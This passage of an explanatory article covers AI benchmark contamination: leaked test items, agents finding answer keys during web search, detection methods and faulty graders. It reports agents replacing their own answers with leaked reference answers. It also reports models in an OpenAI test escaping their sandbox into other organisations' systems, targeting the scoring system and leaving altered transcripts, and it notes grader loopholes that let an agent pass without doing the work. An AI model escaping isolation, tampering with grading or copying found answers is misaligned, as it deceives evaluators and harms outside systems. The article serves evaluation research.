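A leaked item raises a score only if the model retains something useful from it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, and adjustments for later texts can overwrite what the model learned from a page that appeared only once or a few times in the training data. If such forgetting is common in large training runs, the share of test items that leaked will greatly overstate how much the leak raised the score.

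StarCoder's results on APPS fit this idea, although they are indirect evidence. With one attempt, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.4% of the problems that were in its training data. If it had memorised the solutions, it should have solved most of them on every attempt. Its success rate also rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of attempts, to 8.9% with two and 13.3% with three. A model that reliably remembered a few solutions would gain little from extra attempts at those problems, so the successes look more like occasional lucky answers than recall.

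Another explanation, which Zhou and colleagues suggest, is that the solutions were too complex for the model to memorise fully. Their experiment can't distinguish this from forgetting, since they did not test the model soon after it had seen each problem. They also used fairly small models, and larger ones may retain more.

In the experiments that leaked answers deliberately, several models gained more than 30 points after intensive training on those answers, so forgetting can't be assumed either. An exam question published on hundreds of websites may also appear in the training data many times and in several wordings, unlike a puzzle solution in one GitHub repository. Finding an item in the training data is therefore a reason to test for an effect, for example by comparing the model's results on leaked items and equally difficult clean ones, because the finding alone doesn't show how many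 points to subtract.

### Answers found during the test

Forgetting does not protect against run-time leakage, because the model has just read the answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with answers from Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out a wrong answer, compared it with the reference answer it had found, and gave the reference answer instead.

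The agents did better on the leaked questions than on the rest, by more than 10 percentage points for one agent and 20 for another. To check that the leaked questions weren't simply easier, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This test is stronger evidence than the StarCoder comparison because it uses the same questions in both conditions. But so few questions were affected that the leak changed the total score by at most about half a point.

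Blocking one site doesn't remove every copy of the test material. Han and colleagues also limited the agents to pages from before the benchmark's release, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell below the level with unrestricted search. Later pages must have helped, but this comparison can't separate the effect of repeated benchmark answers from that of useful new information. Even with the date limit, the agents did much better than without search, so much of the benefit came from material older than the benchmark.

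The size of the problem also depends on the search tool and the benchmark. In 2025, Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. On GPQA, Perplexity's agents found leaked copies of 2–4% of the questions but answered these no more accurately than the others. They could answer most GPQA questions about as well without searching.

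Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers across the whole web. They gave Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, questions from six medical benchmarks and had an LLM judge check whether the pages the agent opened revealed the answer. Human reviewers confirmed at least 94% of the leaks the judge reported on two of the benchmarks. The judge found 83% of the leaks on the one benchmark where the researchers also measured how many it missed.

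| Medical benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

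MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, has by far the highest leak rate. Its questions have been online for years, and exam-preparation sites often repost them. The agent was right about 95% of the time when it found the answer to a MedMCQA question, compared with about 85% on the other questions. Removing the leaked questions would lower the agent's score by only 2 or 3 points. The leak could have raised the score by more than that if, without it, the agent would have done worse on those questions than on the others.

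Leaked answers can't explain most of what the agents gained from searching. On MedXpertQA, the agent found only 1% of the answers, yet search raised its score by 12 points. The judge probably missed some leaks, but it would have had to miss most of them to explain a gain this large. More likely, the agent found medical information that helped it work out the answers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that run-time leakage, in which an agent finds test material while searching the web, can raise scores by up to 4 percentage points. That figure comes from the medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions for which its search results contained no suspicious link, such as one to a site that hosts datasets. But the agent found the answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which can have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap could be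 due to chance, since only 77 questions had no suspicious link, or to those questions being harder.

Frequent leakage can also have almost no effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could add little to its score. A weaker agent with the same access might have gained much more. Valyu, an agent that appears to search mainly curated sources, found no answers to the same 100 questions. But it found answers to 78% of the questions it tried from PubMedQA, a benchmark based on research articles in the medical database PubMed. Restricting an agent's search therefore prevents leakage only if the sources it can still search don't contain the benchmark's answers.

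Run-time leakage is hardest to define on benchmarks that test web search. BrowseComp consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find online. An agent is meant to find the answers on ordinary web pages, not in a copy of the answer key. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company corrected its BrowseComp scores after improving its method for detecting such shortcuts.

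In the version of the test where several copies of the model work together, the new method flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran these questions, and the model still answered 8 correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have overstated the effect of the leaks, since the model could find most of those answers legitimately. In the single-agent version, Anthropic did mark three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both corrections cover only what the earlier checks had missed, so leaks could raise a score by more than a quarter of a point if there were no checks at all.

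## How can leakage be detected or prevented?

Anthropic could correct its BrowseComp scores because it had a record of what the model looked up during the test. Unless a developer publishes its model's training data, outsiders have to look for signs of leakage during training in how the model behaves, and each sign can have other causes.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect leakage is to search the training data for the benchmark's items. A program breaks each item into short sequences of consecutive words, called n-grams, and looks for the same sequences in the training texts. If enough sequences match, it flags the item.

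Searching training data for benchmark text causes false alarms when an item and a training text share a source. SQuAD, a reading benchmark, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search will find them in most training data even if the questions and answers never leaked (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023, *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*). Searches can also miss reworded copies. A language model can catch many of these by comparing the meaning of each item with that of the most similar training texts, but *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the methods best suited to altered copies are expensive. They also need access to the training data.

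### Unusually probable text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training raises the probability of the texts it learns from, so a benchmark item may be unusually probable if the model has seen it. To check, a researcher feeds the item to the model, combines the probabilities of its tokens, and compares the result with that of similar texts the model can't have seen. This requires access to the probabilities, which many companies don't provide for their closed models.

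Text can also be probable because it is simple or conventional. A 2024 review of 50 papers, *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, tested three common assumptions and found that detection methods based on them could perform about as poorly as random guessing on data used in training.

Researchers have tried combining these weak signals over a whole benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference compares the benchmark with a second set of similar but unseen texts and tests whether the benchmark is more familiar to the model overall. If no unseen set exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small model to generate one. CoDeC places another item from the same benchmark in front of each item. The extra example usually makes the text more probable to a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark, but can make it less probable to a model that was. CoDeC reports the share of items for which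 the probability falls.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested all three methods on 25 models. In one experiment, they used samples of 2,000 texts, about the size of a benchmark, from collections where they knew which texts the models had trained on. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, CoDeC in 16 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC reported leakage in all 32 cases, including the 16 where the model had not trained on the texts.

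Across all experiments, only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. LLM Dataset Inference raised false alarms when the comparison texts differed from the benchmark in style or content. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needed more text than a benchmark contains. CoDeC could not distinguish a benchmark's practice questions from its test questions. This is a serious limitation because developers may legitimately train on the practice questions.

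### The order of the items

Benchmark authors usually publish their items in a file with a fixed order. A model that has read the file several times may find that order more probable than others, while a model that hasn't should have no preference. The test by Oren and colleagues uses this difference. The researcher joins all the items into one long text, records its probability, then shuffles the items and repeats the measurement many times. With m shuffles, of which b are more probable than the published order,

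p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose a researcher makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns each a lower probability than the published order. Then p = 1/100, because if the model had not been trained on the file, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to come first. This is not the probability that the model is clean, which also depends on how common leakage is.

With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/100. This is too weak for a researcher who tests dozens of benchmarks, because some will give low values by chance. Oren and colleagues therefore also split each benchmark into 50 blocks, compared the published order of each block with the average of its shuffles, and tested whether the published order was more probable across the blocks. This method can give a much smaller p without millions of shuffles.

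They checked the test by training a small model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and missed all three that appeared once. In further experiments, the smallest number of copies it could detect was around four. They cite earlier work in which a single copy barely changed scores, so the leaks the test misses may often be harmless.

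They then checked five existing models and found little sign of leakage. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. With nearly 40 comparisons, there was about a 4% chance of at least one p-value this low even if there was no leakage in any model.

The test misses leakage if the training data contains the items in a different order or scattered over many pages. It can also raise a false alarm if the published order isn't random. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used it on multilingual benchmarks and flagged versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral on several, including XQuAD, which has multiple questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, even a model that has never seen the file could assign its order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Benchmark authors can avoid this problem by shuffling their items before publishing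 them.

### Completing an item or guessing a hidden option

Other methods need only the model's written answers, so they also work on closed models. The simplest is to give the model the first part of a benchmark item and compare its continuation with the original. An exact match on a long and unusual sentence is strong evidence of leakage. OpenAI used this kind of recall in its tests on SWE-bench Verified. The lack of a match is weak evidence that the item did not leak, because a model can retain an answer without the exact wording of the question.

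For multiple-choice questions, researchers can hide one of the wrong options, indicate which option is correct, and have the model fill in the missing one. A question has many possible wrong options, so an exact match suggests that the question was in the model's training data. But some wrong options are easy to guess, such as 40 when the visible options are 10, 20 and 30. To allow for this, researchers can run the same test on similar unpublished questions and measure how often the model fills in the hidden option correctly without leakage.

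### New tests built to match

A researcher can also write a new test similar to the old one and compare a model's scores on the two. A model that relies on leaked items should do worse on the new test. This method also requires only the model's answers, but the two tests must be equally hard.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a test of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems before writing a new one with a set number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check. The researchers then discarded more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

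People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems or 4.07 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models whose training data was older than GSM8K also scored about the same on both.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to lose more points, which supports leakage as a cause. The leading models of 2024 lost almost nothing. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised the old ones.

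*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that imperfect matching, or models adapting to GSM8K's style, could also cause such a gap. The checks with people make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but they can't rule out a difference that affects only models.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers and rules to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions from each template, for 5,000 problems in total. In another set, they added an irrelevant detail, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average.

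| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The drops in score from new names and numbers are hard to interpret. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues called most of the drops statistically significant, but they treated the original scores as exact. They concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, which include uncertainty in both scores.

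The new numbers were also slightly larger. Gemma-2-9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, this difference in accuracy alone would lower the score by about 2 points, or a quarter of the drop.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment. Gemma-7B's score fell from 48% to 47.7%, whereas it had originally fallen from 50% to 25.6%. The original table gave 25.6% for both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so one figure may be a copying error. The average drop over 15 models was 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 in the original results. All 15 models still did worse on the altered problems, but these were all based on the same 100 problems. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model's score would fall when the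 numbers were changed.

Chance can't explain the much larger drops in scores when irrelevant details are added to questions. But leakage is only one possible cause, because such details can easily distract a model that hasn't seen the test.

Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, since they are too easy for the strongest models. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B score about 90% on GSM-Symbolic and similarly on GSM8K. Smaller models can still score lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, as did all three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters tested in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026). Extra training on the logic of such problems raised Llama 3.1 8B from 52.9% to 79.6% on GSM-Symbolic, but it still scored higher on GSM8K.

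### Three methods on the same exam

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used several of these methods on MMLU's exam questions. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

One study searched the web for 513 questions as a substitute for searching the training data. It flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The study then hid a wrong option or a word from each of the same questions and had the models fill it in, which flagged 72.5% on average.

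The higher figure is probably much too high. A question counted as leaked if the model produced at least half the words of the hidden option, or the one missing word in the question. But a model, like a person, can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Without unpublished questions for comparison, the experiment can't separate memory from good guessing. The web search can't confirm leakage either, because a page can be online without being in a model's training data.

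In the third test, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points with plain rewording and by 7.0 points when the new version described its subject indirectly instead of naming it. Leakage may not be the cause of these drops, because an indirect description adds a step to the problem and GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes.

The data also shows signs of errors. Accuracy on the original questions averages 61.5% in the results by model but 66.0% in the results by subject, although both should cover the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. That is so low for this model that the harness probably failed to read many of its answers.

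Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that leakage added 5.4 points to scores in science, technology and mathematics. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring the effect, by multiplying an accuracy of 74% by the 18.1% of questions flagged in those subjects and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

### When a method finds nothing

A method may find no leakage because the benchmark is clean or because the benchmark is too small for the method to notice any. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a method is likely to detect:

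smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the strength of the signal. To find e, a researcher runs the method on items known to be leaked and items known to be clean, then divides the difference between the two groups' average results by the standard deviation among the clean items. With the constant 2.486, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real leak.

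With 1,000 items and a signal of 0.5, the method could detect leakage only if about 16% of the items had leaked. Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's training data and found an average leak rate of 4.8% for Python benchmarks. Detecting a leak of that size would take about 10,700 items, more than most benchmarks have. These figures are only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues tested the sample sizes the formula recommended, it failed in all nine cases because its approximation is inaccurate for small samples.

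Combining detection methods might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several detectors and left fewer leaked items in the benchmarks than existing methods did. A thesis on mathematics questions, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025), found that none of its methods reliably separated leaked items from clean ones and that combining them made little difference. The thesis suggests that leaks from ordinary training leave fainter traces than the deliberate leaks researchers often use to test their methods.

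The broadest assessment is a 2026 review by Nourbakhsh and others, which covered 55 studies. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, report that the review concluded no existing method is consistently reliable across types of leakage, levels of access and stages of training. A positive result can be convincing, for example if a model reproduces a long item word for word. A negative result should carry little weight unless the researchers show that their method would have detected a leak large enough to matter.

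### Keeping test material away from models

Because detection is so unreliable, benchmark authors also try to prevent leakage. The available measures block different routes.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Copies of the items | Source documents, later outcomes, familiar patterns, answers on other web pages |
| Marker string | Copies that still contain the string | Copies without it, and all other routes |
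| Items newer than the training data | Copies of the items and, for events still undecided at the cutoff, outcomes | Older source documents, familiar patterns, web search |
| Generated items | Recall of one fixed set of questions and answers | Familiar patterns, if developers train on similar generated items |
| Leakage-resistant dataset | Readable copies of the questions | Source documents, later outcomes, familiar patterns |
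| Restricted harness | Answers found during the test | Everything in the training data |

A held-out set is simple to create, but outsiders can't check its items for errors or rerun the test. Testing a closed model also means sending the items to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but kept some extra problems in case their private test, GSM1k, leaked this way. They promised to release the whole set by June 2025. The gap between scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is good evidence that a private test can expose inflated scores, provided that its items are no harder than the public ones.

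Benchmark authors who publish their items can put a canary string, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers do the filtering and people copy the string along with the items. A student who posts one exam question on a forum won't include the string, and a reworded copy will usually lose it too. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included it. There is much less evidence on how far the strings reduce leakage, because outsiders rarely see what developers filter out.

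Items written after a model's training data ended can't be in that data, unless they repeat older ones. This is a strong guarantee if the model's developer gives the correct date, but it doesn't last. An item from March may be in the training data of a later model whose data runs to June. Benchmark developers therefore have to keep writing new items, and changes in difficulty make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination*, found no standard criteria for judging the quality of these changing benchmarks.

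Generating items from templates takes less work once the templates exist. For GSM-Symbolic, people still reviewed ten questions from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The method is harder to use outside mathematics. If a template changes a patient's age from 30 to 70, the most likely diagnosis may change too, so a doctor would have to check the new answer.

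Developers can also train on generated items. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems that were slightly longer than the originals. The model improved a little on new problems of the same kind but got worse on even longer ones. A higher score on generated items can therefore reflect practice with the templates rather than a broader skill.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it converts each token into lists of numbers and stores some of them to use when writing its answer. Benchmark developers would run each question through a widely used model and publish these stored numbers instead of the words. Training normally requires the words. To test a different model, researchers would convert the numbers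 into that model's format.

The proposal is based on theory and related experiments, not on a test of a finished benchmark. Converting the numbers could also change a model's answers, which would make scores harder to compare.

A more serious weakness of the basic format is that anyone with a copy of the model could recover the question. In the model's first layer, the stored numbers for a token depend only on that token and its position, so someone could calculate these numbers for every token in the vocabulary and find the matches. The format would need further protection before it could keep questions out of training data.

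Of these measures, only a restricted harness addresses run-time leakage. Blocking web access is not always enough, because the test environment may also contain answers, for example in the version history of a program the model has to repair. Angulo and colleagues recommend removing such material and reviewing the transcript of each run. They don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the model obeys.

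Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, so the incident does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary test. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they were targeting the scoring system. The investigators also found that the test transcripts had changed, so Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately.

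## What plays the part of a weak test suite when the answer is not new code?

Even if no answers leak, a weak grader can distort a score. HumanEval originally had too few tests, so it accepted wrong programs. Answer keys, formulas that compare texts, database checks and LLM judges each have their own typical errors.

### Repairing programs and writing tests

Tests can also mislead when the task is to fix a program. Suppose an online shop's software crashes when a customer checks out with an empty basket. A patch that made the software ignore every error at checkout would pass a test with an empty basket, but it would also hide failed payments.

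*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements of this problem by Yu and others. Agents passed the tests with an incorrect patch on 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 5.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests people had checked by hand. These are percentages of tasks, so they don't show what share of all wrong patches the tests accept.

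A benchmark that asks a model to write tests needs a way to grade them. The easiest measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. But running a line doesn't show that it is correct. For example, a function might make delivery free for orders of €50 or more. Two tests, with orders of €80 and €20, can reach 100% coverage. Both would still pass if the programmer had mistakenly written "more than €50" or typed 60 instead of 50.

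Mutation testing grades tests more strictly by planting small faults in a correct program and counting how many the tests catch. Suppose one fault replaces "at least" with "more than", another replaces 50 with 60, and the last swaps the two outcomes. The two tests catch only the swap. A third test with an order of exactly €50 catches the other two faults, although coverage stays at 100%. The grader must also run the tests on the correct program, because a test that always fails would otherwise count as catching every fault. Planted faults are often simpler than real ones, so tests that catch every planted fault may still miss real ones.

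### Answer keys

An answer key makes grading fast and consistent, but it keeps any mistakes its compilers made. Students collected MMLU's exam questions from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors including copying mistakes (such as a key that has C where the source has B) and questions with missing context. The project produced MMLU-Redux, a set of MMLU questions that experts rechecked.

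Current models can help find errors that reviewers missed. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study dated 1 December by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of these, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that Yue and Vance could settle, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

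One question is about importing a Chinese-made entertainment system into the United States. According to the answer key, both net exports and GDP fall. The models answered that only net exports fall, which is correct, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself.

MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these 63 keys, along with 51 others that the 12 models did not unanimously reject, so unanimous disagreement caught only 40% of the errors already known. If it catches the same share of all errors, the 63 confirmed cases imply about 160 wrong keys, or 3% of the questions. This rough estimate is probably low, because the errors that experts notice may also be the easiest for models to detect. With 3% of the keys wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 97%.

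Agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct when the questions are harder. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight answers from the same model all agreed on 59% of the questions in the medical benchmark MedQA, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers did not match the answer key. On the harder MedXpertQA, the eight agreed on only 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers did not match the key. If all of the MedXpertQA mismatches were errors in the key, the key would be wrong on 23% of the benchmark, which is unlikely.

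Different models can also share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% by chance. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, which mark both models wrong when they agree on the right answer. But shared errors are common enough that a person should check a disputed key before changing it.

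*From Small to Large* (2026) used models for that check. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 medical questions, most of which the leading models had disagreed on, and flagged 136 answer keys as wrong, outdated or open to dispute. A second reviewer was then told to defend the published keys, and 125 flags survived. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points. The second review helps guard against hasty corrections, but it can't rule out misconceptions that the auditor shares with the models under test.

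### Physics benchmarks with wrong solutions

Experts make mistakes in answer keys too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several of them. When the researchers consulted the physicists again, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions showed that Astra had been right. With web search, Astra solved all but one of the 50 problems.

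Rechecking only a model's apparent failures can raise its score but never lower it. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, nobody notices. This probably didn't happen often in TheoPhysEval, because most answers are numbers that are hard to get by accident.

Physicists often give a result as a formula, which can take many equivalent forms. Chandra and colleagues did not want to rely on a language model to recognise them all, so they required numerical answers. For a problem about axions, hypothetical particles that can turn into light, they supplied specific masses and other values and asked for the resulting rates. Numerical answers are simple to grade, but they test a formula only at the chosen values.

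Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six existing physics benchmarks. They sorted 308 apparent errors, most of them made by GPT-5.6 Sol, into faults in the benchmark's questions or solutions, mistakes by the grader, and real mistakes by the model. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. The last two columns of the table show GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

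| Benchmark | Benchmark faults | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before audit | Score after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

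The scores rose for different reasons. On Humanity's Last Exam, the audit removed 86 of 202 questions. The model's scores correspond to about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 after it. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from dropping questions, and it is justified only if the auditors were right that those questions were flawed. On PHYBench, the audit removed only 13 of 100 questions, but the number of answers counted as correct rose from about 27 to 79, so better grading accounts for most of the increase.

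For four of the six benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that every attempt had failed. They could therefore find false fails but not false passes, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. The audit still shows that most of these apparent failures were not mistakes in physics.

### Formulas that compare texts

A program that checks answers against a key can reject a correct answer because of its format. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong describes a grader that marks "4.00" wrong because the key has "4". *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured such errors on NQ-open, a set of short factual questions. Comparison with the key rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right, compared with 4–13% on two other sets of questions.

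Longer texts rarely match a reference exactly, so some benchmarks use overlap formulas such as ROUGE. Another well-known one is BLEU, originally designed for machine translation. In its usual form, it calculates the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. With these four shares as p₁ to p₄,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

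where B is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. If the answer is at least as long as the reference, B is 1.

Suppose that the reference summary of a doctor's note is "The patient should stop taking warfarin before surgery", and that two models produce these summaries:

| Summary | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should keep taking warfarin before surgery | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.50 |
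| Warfarin must be paused ahead of the operation | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The first summary gets one word wrong, and following it could cause dangerous bleeding because warfarin prevents clotting. But it scores 0.50 because it shares most of its wording with the reference. The second summary gives the correct advice but scores 0 because it shares only "warfarin" and "the" with the reference. Some versions of BLEU adjust the zeros slightly, but the first summary would still score higher.

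Formulas for comparing equations can fail in a similar way. PHYBench uses one based on edit distance, which is roughly the number of changes needed to turn one expression into another. In one problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top of them. Each ball has weight P, and the reference answer for the tension in the rope is √6P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an equal answer, P/(3√6), but received no credit. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics both grade by fixed rules, and Ansari and colleagues attribute 88 of the 130 apparent errors on them to the grader. On UGPhysics, where a language model helps with the grading, they attribute only 3 of 22 to the grader.

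Using a symbolic mathematics program to check whether two expressions are equal can often fix this kind of grader. Summaries are harder to grade, because adding reference texts with different wording would give the correct warfarin summary a better chance of a high score, but the wrong one would still score well. A more direct fix is to check for the facts that matter, such as whether the summary tells the patient to stop the drug.

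### Checks of an agent's end state

Database checks like those in EnterpriseOps-Gym can wrongly pass an agent when the right action is to change nothing. τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, includes some requests that the agent should refuse, such as one to change a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The GPT-4o agent may have followed the rules in many cases and failed in others because it tried to help. The score therefore doesn't show whether an agent understood the ticket rules or even read them.

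A check can also accept a wrong answer because it contains the right words. If the correct answer is "Tuesday", a program that searches for this word will also accept "not Tuesday" or a list of all seven days. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in text matching raised scores on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, by 5.2%. They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, which is based on freelance software jobs, without completing any of the tasks.

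They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks in all. Seven had faults in how they graded results, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible requests. These figures date from 2025, and benchmarks of this kind have changed since then.

Some repairs take little work. Running a do-nothing agent on every benchmark would show how many tasks it passes, giving readers a baseline for other scores. When an agent should refuse a request, the grader can also require it to give the correct reason. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the database that the task should not affect, so that an agent can't pass if it books the right flight but deletes someone else's booking.

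A strict check can also wrongly fail an agent. If two flights satisfy a customer's request, the grader has to accept either one. The list of acceptable end states can become long, but leaving one out penalises an agent for a reasonable choice. Zhu and colleagues used their recommendations to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

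### LLM judges

A language model can act as a judge of answers that can't be graded with an answer key or formula. It either picks the better of two answers or checks a single answer against criteria. Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but even a poor judge can have a high agreement rate. If a judge and a person each accept 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time.

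Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p as the observed agreement and c as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two random graders would get 0.

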